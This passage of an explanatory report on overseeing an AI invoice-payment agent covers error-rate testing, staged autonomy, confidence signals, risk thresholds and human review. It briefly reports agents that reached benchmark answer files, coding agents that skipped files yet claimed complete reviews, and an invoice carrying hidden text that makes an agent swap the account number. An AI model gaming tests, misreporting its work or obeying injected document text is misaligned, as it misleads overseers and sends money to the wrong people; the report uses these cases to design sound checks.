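Here $\rho$ is the agent's chance of success on a task, $\tau^2$ measures how much that chance varies between tasks, and the bar means an average over tasks. More attempts per task shrink the second term, which reflects luck within each task, but leave the first unchanged. If the company ran 50 invoices 20 times each without an error, the 1,000 results would still cover only 50 different invoices, so the upper limit on the error rate for new invoices would be about 6%.

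Testing on more tasks reduces both terms, but only if the tasks resemble the company's work. Suppose an agent gets 0.1% of digital invoices and 1% of scanned ones wrong. Its error rate is 0.19% on a benchmark where 10% of the invoices are scans, but 0.55% at a company where half are. The agent would therefore meet the 0.3% threshold on the benchmark but not at the company.

Agents can also score well without being able to do the work. The Princeton researchers audited their GAIA tests and found that agents could reach a file containing the answers, and that some had looked up the answers on websites hosting the benchmark. The researchers closed these routes before publishing their final results.

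Tests based on real company work are more informative. *AlphaEval* (2026) contains 94 tasks from seven companies, and the best agent scored an average of only 64.41. But a company whose work differs from theirs still can't infer its own error rate from that score. Benchmarks can help it choose two or three agents to try in shadow mode.

### Widening permission in stages

GitLab, which makes software-development tools, recommends that an agent first suggest actions, then act with a person's approval, and finally act alone within limits. The organisation should set a required success rate over enough cases before each step. GitLab doesn't say how many cases are enough, but the calculations above do. For invoice payments, the stages could look like this:

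| Stage | What the agent does | What the company requires first |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | proposes payments that nobody acts on | successful tests on old invoices and a copy of the payment system |
| Approval | prepares payments for a clerk to release | no more than 2 errors in 630 shadow payments |
| Limited autonomy | pays small invoices from familiar suppliers, up to a daily cap | no more than 3 errors in 300 such invoices |
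| Wider autonomy | pays other invoices up to a money limit | no more than 43 errors in 18,600 payments |

The third stage needs less evidence because mistakes on small invoices cost less. If a wrong payment at this stage loses $200 on average, a $6 review breaks even at an error rate of 3%. Removing these invoices raises the average loss per mistake among the rest, so the company should recalculate the error threshold and the size of the test for the last stage.

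In the approval stage, an accountant should judge a random sample of the agent's original drafts without seeing the clerk's decisions, because the approval record reflects the clerk's work as well as the agent's.

*The Integrator Advantage* advises smaller companies to avoid autonomous payment and try an agent that reports on problem invoices instead. This advice makes sense for a company that pays 50 invoices a week, which would need 20 weeks to collect 1,000 payments and about seven years to collect 18,600.

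GitLab suggests that once an agent has met the required success rate, managers regularly ask why they haven't given it more autonomy. That question is reasonable for refunds, but the company already has reason to keep reviewing changes of bank details, because it can't collect enough evidence in time and a review costs only $30.

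## Judging how doubtful a particular action is

At an error rate of 0.2%, the finance agent gets 8 of each week's 4,000 invoice payments wrong. Reviewing all 4,000 would cost $24,000, which is more than the $16,000 the mistakes would cost with no review. If the company could pick out 400 payments that included 6 of the 8 mistakes, and reviewers caught all 6, it would spend $2,400 on review and lose $4,000 on the other two mistakes, for a total of $6,400.

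To pick out those payments, the company needs a signal that it can observe before a payment goes out and that is related to whether the payment is wrong. Ranking payments by this signal is enough to find the 400 most doubtful ones, but to decide whether a particular payment is worth reviewing, the company also needs the probability that it is wrong, which it can compare with the 0.3% break-even.

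### Where the signals come from

The simplest signal is the agent's stated confidence, which is often badly wrong. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six freely downloadable language models on eight datasets, including trivia questions and extracting fields from text. Average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while average error ranged from 3% to 80%. The models were most overconfident on the tasks where they made the most mistakes.

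*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident. For example, an agent that looks up a supplier online may become more confident in an account number even if it finds nothing reliable.

A language model also calculates a probability for each piece of text it writes. If it chose a digit in an account number that was only slightly more probable than the next candidate, the account number is doubtful. However, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) points out that many commercial services provide these probabilities only after the model has finished, or not at all.

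Another signal is agreement between repeated runs. The company could have the agent read the same invoice ten times, without repeating the payment, and count how often it gets the same account number. Kotte compared such signals using a measure that is roughly the chance that a right answer gets a better score than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal would score 1. Agreement was the best signal on seven of the eight datasets and reached 0.82 on one set of trivia questions. On the eighth, a task of extracting fields into a fixed format, the gap between the top two probabilities scored 0.82, compared with 0.73 for agreement. That task is the closest to reading an invoice, so the company should try both signals on its own work.

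Agreement between repeated runs can't reveal a mistake the agent makes every time. A second model that reads the original invoice and purchase order might detect such a mistake, particularly if the second model comes from a different developer and doesn't see the first model's reasoning.

Plain rules don't depend on any model's confidence. The company could hold a payment if the account number differs from the one on file, the supplier is new, or the amount is more than three times what that supplier usually charges. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also recommends asking a person whenever a task falls outside the agent's defined scope. Such rules can stop a mistake even when the agent is confident, including one caused by a fraudster, but they would miss an ordinary-looking invoice for goods that never arrived.

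### Checking confidence against results

A calibration test groups past actions by stated confidence and counts the mistakes in each group. The company can reuse the 18,600 payments that its accountants judged in the last acceptance test. Suppose 37 were wrong:

| Stated confidence | Payments | Mistakes expected at that confidence | Actual mistakes | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 15,000 | 15 | 12 | 0.08% |
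| 99.5% | 2,600 | 13 | 5 | 0.19% |
| 99% | 700 | 7 | 7 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 300 | 15 | 13 | 4.3% |

The agent is fairly well calibrated except in the 99.5% group, where its stated confidence is too low. Applying the break-even rule to that stated confidence would send the group to review, because 99.5% is below the required 99.7%. But reviewing those 2,600 payments would cost $15,600 and prevent only $10,000 of losses. The company should therefore compare the break-even probability with the actual error rate, not with the agent's stated confidence.

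Five mistakes are too few to show whether that group's error rate is above or below the 0.3% break-even, though. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.45%. The company can be more certain that the 99% group's error rate is above break-even, because its interval starts at about 0.4%.

A group in the table can also include some kinds of payment with a higher error rate than the group as a whole. Suppose 500 of the payments with 99.9% confidence went to new suppliers, and these included 8 of the group's 12 mistakes. Their error rate would be 1.6%, and reviewing them would cost $3,000 and prevent $16,000 of losses. The company should therefore repeat the test for each important kind of case, such as new suppliers, scanned invoices and foreign currencies.

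If the company reviewed those 500 payments and everything at 99% confidence or below, it would check 1,500 of the 18,600 payments and find 28 of the 37 mistakes. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic because the company chose the groups after seeing where the mistakes were, so it should confirm the result on new payments.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a signal useful. Suppose 20 of 1,000 payments are wrong. An agent that reports 98% confidence in every payment is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help reviewers choose which ones to check. Another agent, equally well calibrated, reports 100% for 900 payments, all of them correct, and 80% for the other 100, which include all 20 mistakes. Its signal is far more useful because reviewers can find every mistake by checking only those 100 payments.

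Shaikh recommends the Brier score, which measures both qualities. For each payment, the company subtracts the stated confidence from 1 if the payment was right or from 0 if it was wrong, squares the difference, and averages the results. A lower score is better. The first agent scores 0.0196 and the second 0.016.

### Letting the model decide whether to ask

A company could tell the agent to consult a person whenever the agent is unsure, instead of setting a threshold itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how their eight language models make that choice, using cases about toxic comments and film preferences as well as hotel cancellations and loan approvals. Each model made a prediction, then decided whether to act on it or hand the case to a person.

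To separate this choice from the models' beliefs about their own accuracy, the researchers told them how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases. For example, a model might read that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loans. The researchers varied this figure and estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half its cases. The last column below shows how many times as much as a review a mistake would have to cost for that threshold to be right, by the break-even formula:

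| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would hand over more than half its cases even if the prediction were known to be right. Neither size nor developer predicted how cautious a model was. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano come from the same company, but their thresholds differ by 38 percentage points.

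None of these thresholds suits the finance agent's invoices, where a mistake costs 333 times as much as a review. Replacing one model with another could also change how often a company's agent escalates to a human, even if its instructions stay the same.

The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Overconfident models didn't necessarily act most readily. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, yet it handed over most of its cases. The company should therefore measure an agent's calibration separately from how readily it hands over cases.

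DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the behaviour. They told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as a handover, so the right policy was to hand over whenever the stated accuracy was below 75%. The percentages show how often each model followed that policy:

| Conditions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
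| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and extra reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Combining the two helped both models most, but even GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice about one time in eight. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 for the others, so their results are less certain.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked solutions that took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of handing over. The model then chose correctly in nearly every test, including tests on film preferences, which it had not seen in training.

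Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the model was right only about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, that tended to be too high. When a mistake cost four times as much as a handover, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The invented figure mattered less at high cost ratios, because handing over was the right choice at almost any plausible accuracy.

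So the training taught the model to apply the break-even formula, but not to recognise when it was likely to be wrong. A company would still have to supply the error rate for each kind of case, from something like the calibration table. Ordinary software can then do the multiplication and hold the payment more dependably than a language model.

### Training a program to predict mistakes

A company with enough cases already judged right or wrong can combine several weak signals to predict errors. Bachar and colleagues did this for the content-moderation systems whose review costs they estimated. They trained a simple statistical model on examples of right and wrong decisions to learn how much weight to give each signal. The signals were the language model's answer probabilities, its stated confidence, and two special answers it could give, one for when it lacked evidence and one for when the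 moderation policy didn't cover the case.

On a set of English texts, the predictor ranked GPT-4o mini's right decisions above its wrong ones with a score of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best single signal. The score improved for all seven models tested on these texts, though only slightly for GPT-4o. This measure doesn't depend on the double-counted costs, so it is better evidence than the reported savings.

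Removing any group of signals raised the cost. Removing stated confidence raised it by roughly 5% to 15%, so even a poorly calibrated confidence score can be useful alongside other signals.

The predictor did less well on short videos in 12 languages. Its ranking score beat the best single signal for only three of nine models, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite it fell from 0.75 to 0.68. One possible reason is that it had about 800 videos to learn from, compared with about 3,500 text examples.

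Collecting enough labelled mistakes is difficult when an agent is accurate. The text test alone contained 150 wrong decisions. At a 0.2% error rate, the finance agent would have to process 75,000 payments, which would take nearly 19 weeks, to make that many mistakes, and someone would have to identify them. The company could add mistakes from earlier versions of the agent, but it would then have to correct the predicted probabilities for the inflated share of mistakes in the data, as Elkan recommends.

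Bachar and colleagues also found that asking the models to reason step by step inflated their confidence and worsened their calibration. Reasoning helped in the hotel and loan experiments, but there the models already had an accuracy figure and only had to weigh it against the costs. Reasoning can improve that comparison without giving a model a better idea of its own accuracy.

The two special answers also help send each case to the right person. If an agent reports that a purchase order is missing, a clerk can look for it. If company policy doesn't specify whether to pay a late-delivery surcharge, a manager should set a rule, because otherwise reviewers will see the same question every week.

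### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold on a doubt score so that the expected loss stays below a set limit. It works with any score, even a badly calibrated one. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents' tool calls.

Suppose an early version of the finance agent gives each invoice a doubt score from 0 to 1, and the company wants at most a 1% chance that a payment is both released and wrong. An accountant first judges 999 past payments. The company then tries different thresholds and counts the mistakes that each would have released. A threshold passes if

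$$\frac{\text{released mistakes} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where $n$ is the number of judged payments and $\alpha$ is the limit. The company uses the highest threshold that passes:

| Release if the doubt score is at most | Released | Released and wrong | Adjusted rate | Within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 2 | 0.3% | yes |
| 0.2 | 800 | 5 | 0.6% | yes |
| 0.3 | 900 | 9 | 1.0% | yes |
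| 0.4 | 960 | 14 | 1.5% | no |

Here the agent can pay any invoice with a score of up to 0.3, and the rest go to a clerk. The added 1 counts the next payment as a released mistake, which leaves a margin for the uncertainty in a small sample. A better doubt score wouldn't change the limit, but it would let the agent release more payments within it.

The method assumes that the judged payments and future ones are exchangeable, which roughly means they could have come in any order from the same pile. A change in the invoices or the model voids the guarantee, as it does for Cho and Sun's release rules.

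Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee holds only on average over all the samples the company might have drawn. A sample that happens to contain few mistakes could lead the company to choose a threshold that is too loose. The formula permits a 0.3% limit after 333 judged payments with no released mistakes, whereas the rule of three requires 1,000 because it gives 95% confidence about the particular agent being tested. Stricter versions of conformal risk control also provide such confidence, but they need more data.

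A limit on the average doesn't identify which reviews are worthwhile either. The agent that gets 0.2% of payments wrong already meets a 0.3% limit, so conformal risk control could let it release every payment without review. Yet reviewing its 400 most doubtful payments would save the company $9,600 a week. It makes more sense to choose reviews by the break-even probability and use conformal risk control to cap the remaining errors.

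### When no useful threshold exists

Kotte studied a version of the method that limits the error rate among released answers, with 90% confidence. If the model's overall error rate $\mu$ is higher than the limit $\alpha$, the share of answers it must hold back is at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the limit is 1%. Even a perfect doubt score, which held back only wrong answers, would have to hold back 41 of them to bring the error rate among the rest below 1%. Real scores also hold back some correct answers, so they have to hold back more than 41 answers in total.

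On one set of factual questions, the models were wrong about 80% of the time. If at most 10% of the answers that skip review can be wrong, at least 78% of all answers would have to go to a person, however good the doubt score. A company can calculate this minimum from an accuracy test before paying for a review trigger.

Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, with limits of up to 20%. The method found a certifiable threshold in only 51, 72 or 80 of them (7% to 11%), depending on the statistical formula. Most of these were cases where answer quality barely varied. Field extraction, where the average error was about 3%, was the easiest task to certify. Merging several signals into one score didn't make any more of the combinations certifiable.

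The certificates it did issue were reliable under stable conditions. None of the 80 thresholds exceeded its limit on the test data, and only 1 of 409 did across five random divisions of the data. However, certificates are hardest to get for the tasks where companies most need them.

They also failed when conditions changed. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another without recalibrating. The error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 tests. The new datasets were also much harder, with overall error rates of at least 40%, so staying within the limit would have required withholding at least a third of the answers.

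### Setting a separate limit for each field

In an example from Rahman and colleagues, hidden text in an invoice makes an agent replace the supplier's account number. The other fields can all still be correct, so if the company measures the share of fields that are wrong, the payment looks mostly right even though all the money goes to the wrong account.

Suppose an agent fills in 4,000 payments a week, each with eight fields, and the company allows 1% of all fields to be wrong. The limit then permits 320 mistakes in 32,000 fields. If they are all in the account number, 8% of the payments go to the wrong account and the company is still within its limit. In the benchmarks Rahman and colleagues used, fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% overall limit allowed an error rate of about 8% in those fields.

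Counting whole actions instead of fields doesn't always solve the problem. A 1% error limit on all the finance agent's weekly actions would permit 101 mistakes, so all 100 changes of bank details could be wrong without exceeding the limit.

Rahman and colleagues propose sorting fields by role, such as destinations, passwords, commands and ordinary content, and applying conformal risk control to each group separately. Their doubt score measures whether a field's value looks more like text from an untrusted document than like the user's request. They tested the method on recorded runs of six models from two collections of simulated attacks. In one collection, a single 10% limit across all fields kept total violations to 2.9% but let through every attack on a destination field.

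Separate limits stopped all the attacks but also much of the useful work. Without any defence, 39.7% of attacks succeeded and the agents completed 35.1% of their tasks. With the separate limits, the agents completed only 9.9% of tasks if the system rejected suspicious calls, or an estimated 25.2% if it restored the trusted value instead. The system also interfered with almost a third of harmless fields. A simpler fixed threshold for each field allowed 2.1% of attacks, but it interfered with only 6.6% of harmless fields and preserved more of the work.

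Rare fields are also hard to certify, because the smallest limit the formula can support with $n$ calibration examples is $1/(n+1)$. The test data had at most 22 password fields for each calibration, too few for a limit below about 4%. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled passwords with destinations and commands, but the pooled limit can again hide errors in the rarest group.

An agent that is vulnerable to attacks can still have a low error rate if attacks are rare. If 1 invoice in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction and the agent obeys every such instruction, only 0.1% of its account numbers are wrong, which is within a 1% limit. To detect the weakness, the company has to test the agent on invoices that contain test attacks and measure the share that succeed.

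For account numbers, a rule that holds any payment to an account not on file works better than a statistical limit. Statistical limits are more useful for fields with no exact value to check against, such as the expense category or the explanation in an email to a supplier.

### Handing over partway through a task

If a person checks only the final result of a task with many steps, the agent may waste hours on a failed approach or send an email that nobody can unsend. It can be better to judge the task as it proceeds and hand it to a person when success looks unlikely.

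Shaikh derives a simple rule for this, in which the agent hands over when its estimated chance of success $B$ satisfies

$$B < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{k}{L}$$

Here $q$ is the helper's chance of success, $\gamma$ the cost of handing over, $L$ the cost of a wrong result, and $k$ the cost of the agent's remaining steps. Suppose a clerk gets 99.9% of disputed invoices right, each invoice takes $6 of the clerk's time, and a mistake costs $2,000. Ignoring $k$, which is small, the agent should hand over an invoice when its own chance of getting it right is below about 99.6%.

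This rule can make an agent give up too soon because it ignores what the agent might learn from its next step. In Shaikh's simulation, an agent using this rule handed over 68% of tasks, most of them at the first step, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. With a rule that accounted for the value of waiting, the agent handed over 40% of tasks, and 96.0% of the final answers were right.

Shaikh also tested handovers on 257 programming tasks, from a small model to a larger one rather than to a person. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% of the tasks. With a fixed threshold, it handed over 37% of them, on average 29% of the way through, and the two models together solved 74.7% of all the tasks. They generated slightly less text than the small model did alone, because the small model abandoned many failed attempts early. But the larger model's text costs more to produce, so the total cost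 would probably have been higher.

Early handovers rely on weaker evidence. At the start of a task, the estimate of success was little better than guessing, with a ranking score of 0.51. The score rose to 0.76 only at the end. Errors are most harmful when the agent is confident it is right. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help less often.

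A second model, called a verifier, can score each of the agent's steps, but repeated checks raise the number of false alarms. If each of ten checks has an independent 2% chance of stopping a good run, about 18% of good runs will be stopped. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating each score doesn't solve this.

The method tracks an alarm level during each run, which reflects how much more typical the verifier's scores so far are of failing runs than of successful ones. It sets the threshold for stopping a run so that few past successful runs would have exceeded it, based on the highest alarm level each one reached. In one test on questions that required several searches, the aim was to stop no more than 40% of successful runs. Using the verifier's scores directly stopped 60% of them, while the method stopped 31% and caught 78% of the failing runs.

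By default, this method limits false alarms rather than missed failures. That makes sense if the main concern is wasted computing time, but a company making payments would care more about missed failures. Sadhuka and colleagues note that users can reverse the method to limit those instead. The method would then need to be calibrated on past failures. To be 95% confident of missing at most 5% of failures, the company would need at least 59 past failures, and the finance agent would take more than seven weeks to produce that many.

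Another approach sets the threshold according to how many handovers the helpers can manage. *LEASH* (2026), a method for agents that operate a computer, takes the highest doubt score from each past task and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of tasks would exceed it. Setting the threshold from the scores of individual steps would hand over too many tasks, because one doubtful step is enough to trigger a handover. This method keeps the workload predictable, but it doesn't control how often the remaining tasks fail.

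When the helper is a person, the agent may also have to wait for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that need a missing piece of information and share one person, who can answer only one question at a time. Once an agent has no other work, two thresholds determine whether it should search again or ask, depending on how many searches have failed. An agent with other work may do better to ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits. But if every agent does this, the person gets more questions.

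The finance agent could ask about a missing purchase order and process other invoices while it waits for a clerk to reply. When it hands over a task, it should include the documents it used and a log of every action it has completed, taken from the payment system rather than from its own description of what it did. Otherwise a clerk who takes over halfway through might pay a supplier the agent has already paid.

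## Making human review catch the errors

A review prevents a loss only if the reviewer recognises the mistake and stops it. The calculations for the finance agent assumed that reviewers catch 70%, 95% or all of the wrong actions they see, but those rates were invented. Real rates can be much lower, so a company should account for its reviewers' error rate as well as the agent's.

### People who checked and still missed the error

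In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

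Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would tell a company very little.

Most participants did make an effort to check. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
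| Checked a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects in other ways.) The biggest drop comes between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, people made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, confirming that a payment matches the invoice total can't expose a wrong account number.

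Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. The study shows that telling people to look for evidence isn't enough, because they also need to know what evidence would reveal a mistake.

Knowing the work seems to help reviewers catch errors. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The finance company should probably choose reviewers for their understanding of invoices rather than their skill with AI tools.

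Participants also spent longer on tasks where they recognised the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 when they didn't. Part of that difference is time spent fixing the code, so the study doesn't show that slower review catches more defects, but rewarding reviewers for speed is still risky.

Other organisations cannot assume the 39% applies to them, because the tasks were short, one participant said the work felt low-stakes, and the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

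### Approval by habit

The finance agent's reviewers will see mostly correct payments, week after week, and may stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this "approval fatigue" among users of Claude Code, its coding agent, which used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of these requests.

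Perfectly careful users would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. How often people stop dangerous commands is a more useful measure. According to the blog Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If reviewers caught 13.6% of errors, reviewing one of the finance agent's invoices would be worth the cost only if the chance of an error were above 2.2%.

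Anthropic's replacement is a classifier, a program that judges each command before it runs. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did as well late in a session as early. These figures help Anthropic justify a change to its own product, so independent tests would be useful. The catch rate should also be read alongside the number of false alarms, because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that a company should test an automatic check before assuming that a person is safer.

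Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans in which the agent sets out what it intends to do. Some of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than mistakes, but users are evidently reading the plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, found that they did little monitoring while an agent worked. They did much of their oversight beforehand, by setting limits and planning the task with the agent.

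A company can help reviewers stay attentive by asking them for fewer, larger decisions. Suppose a finance agent needs to move 300 past expenses from one account to another. A clerk who has to approve each one will soon be clicking without reading. The agent could instead propose a rule for the move and list the affected expenses, and the clerk could judge the rule and check a sample. This wouldn't work for bank details, because every new account number needs its own check.

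### How much review a system needs

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how much human review different agents would need to reach the same overall reliability. The agents answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Each agent gave a confidence level with its answer, and answers with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

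Working alone, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. GPT-5.4 therefore needed 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases despite having nearly the same accuracy, mainly because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

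The exact gap is less certain than it looks because agents tend to repeat the same few confidence levels, so the threshold can move only in jumps. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 both overshot the target, with estimated reliabilities of 82.8% and 85.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and the procedure found no usable threshold for it short of reviewing every case.

No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of the cases sent to a person would end up correct. They then calculated the lowest percentage at which each system would still qualify, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. These minimums are more useful to a company than the assumed 90%, because the company can test whether its own reviewers meet them.

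The minimum is the share of reviewed cases that must end up correct, not the share of errors that reviewers must catch. Some cases are already right when they are sent for review. Suppose half are, and the clinicians leave those alone but correct only 39% of the wrong ones, the same share that participants corrected in the coding study. About 70% of the reviewed cases would then end up correct, just enough for Sonnet 5 but too few for GPT-5.4.

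Reviewer accuracy limits what any threshold can achieve. If reviewers get 90% of cases right and the agent does no better on the cases it handles alone, the whole system cannot exceed 90% accuracy, however many cases go to a person.

### What the reviewer has to see

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human reviewer is not a meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or see the action only after it has taken effect. Reviewers need an independent basis for judging the action and the power to stop it.

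An agent's own summary isn't independent. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. The finance company should therefore treat a line such as "account number verified" as a claim for the reviewer to check:

| Action | What the agent might write | What the reviewer needs |
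|---|---|---|
| Invoice payment | "Invoice matches purchase order" | the invoice, purchase order and delivery record side by side, plus the account number on file |
| Change of bank details | "Supplier confirmed the new account" | the request as it arrived, and a phone number from the existing record |
| Small refund | "Customer is eligible" | the order, any earlier refunds, and the relevant part of the returns policy |

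Ordinary software should fetch these documents directly from the company's systems. If the agent chooses them, a fraudulent invoice that has misled the agent may also determine what the reviewer sees.

The screen should show why the payment was held and what the automatic checks have and haven't covered. One participant in the coding study saw the tests pass and assumed the solution was correct. Another noticed that the supplied example didn't test one of the requirements, tested it and found the defect. A note such as "amount and supplier name match, account number not compared" would show every reviewer what still needs checking.

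It may also help to hide the agent's answer at first. The clerk could type the last four digits of the account number from the contract, and the software could compare them with the agent's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think about a problem before or while a machine helps them. It takes extra time, so the company should use it only for the fields where a mistake would do the most harm.

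Tan and colleagues, who tested partial human review of research papers, give a more general rule for choosing what people check. A person's judgement on one aspect of a case is most useful if it affects the final decision and can't already be predicted from the AI's assessment. Choosing aspects by importance alone did substantially worse. Choosing those where the AI and people disagreed most also did substantially worse, because a consistent disagreement can be corrected without a reviewer. If an agent always enters the due date one day late, software can subtract a day, and the clerk can check the account number instead.

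### Measuring the catch rate

A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate much as the coding study did, by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. The finance company could copy past payments, change one detail in each and put the copies in the normal review queue. The payment system must refuse to pay a planted case even if a reviewer approves it, and the company should test that block before planting any cases. Reviewers should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones.

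Suppose the company plants 100 wrong payments of four kinds:

| Planted error | Planted | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 25 | 24 |
| Duplicate invoice | 25 | 21 |
| Supplier with a similar name | 25 | 15 |
| One wrong digit in the account number | 25 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

Reviewers caught 70% of the errors overall, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 79%. But they stopped only 40% of the wrong account numbers, which may be the most expensive errors, so the company should leave comparing account numbers to software.

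The overall figure also depends on the mix of planted errors. If half of the agent's real mistakes were wrong account numbers and the rest were split evenly among the other three kinds, the same reviewers would catch 60% of them. The company should weight the catch rate for each kind of error by that kind's share of the mistakes it finds in its audits.

It should also count how many correct payments reviewers block, especially if it punishes them for missed errors, because that would encourage them to reject too many.

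Planting errors can also make reviewers more alert. In the coding study, participants who had just seen the agent visibly fail fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the next task. If a correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the effect is real, planting errors regularly could keep reviewers attentive, but their catch rate might fall once the company stopped, so it should keep planting a few. Ten a week would take about an hour of review time and produce 100 results in ten weeks.

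Reviewers should learn afterwards which planted errors they missed. Participants in the coding study saw the results of their first three tasks before they started the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because there was no comparison group that didn't see its results. Participants' confidence hardly changed, which is another reason to measure reviewers' performance instead of asking them about it.

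### Staffing the finance team

Reviewing everything the finance agent does would take 850 hours a week and cost $51,000. Once the agent has passed its tests, the company could use this plan instead:

| Work | Cases a week | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Review every change of bank details | 100 | 50 |
| Review the most doubtful 20% of payments | 800 | 80 |
| Audit a random 5% of the other payments | 160 | 16 |
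| Audit a random 2% of refunds | 120 | 8 |
| Total | 1,180 | 154 |

The plan costs $9,240 a week, 82% less than reviewing everything. It covers 800 doubtful payments, although by the earlier calculation the top 400 should contain 6 of the week's 8 mistakes. If the next 400 contain one more, reviewing them would cost $2,400 and prevent a loss of at most $2,000. But the company based its ranking on past payments, and the ranking may do worse on new ones. Reviewing the second 400 is a reasonable precaution until the company has confirmed that the ranking works on new payments.

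With a 70% catch rate, reviewers would stop about five of the seven mistakes in the 800 payments and approve the other two. One more mistake would go out unreviewed, so most of the remaining losses would come from payments that a person had reviewed. Raising the catch rate to 90% would save another $2,800 a week, whereas reviewing the other 3,200 payments would cost $19,200 and stop at most one mistake.

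For the random audits, software should choose the payments after the agent has released them, so that neither the agent nor the clerks can influence the choice. An accountant who didn't work on the payment should judge it from the original documents. At 160 audits a week, the company would need a little over six weeks to check the 1,000 payments needed to rule out an error rate of 0.3%, assuming all of them are correct.

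The refund audit covers 24 refunds a day. If clerks check these before the rest of the day's refunds go out, the audit can also serve as the daily check for a fault that affects many refunds at once.

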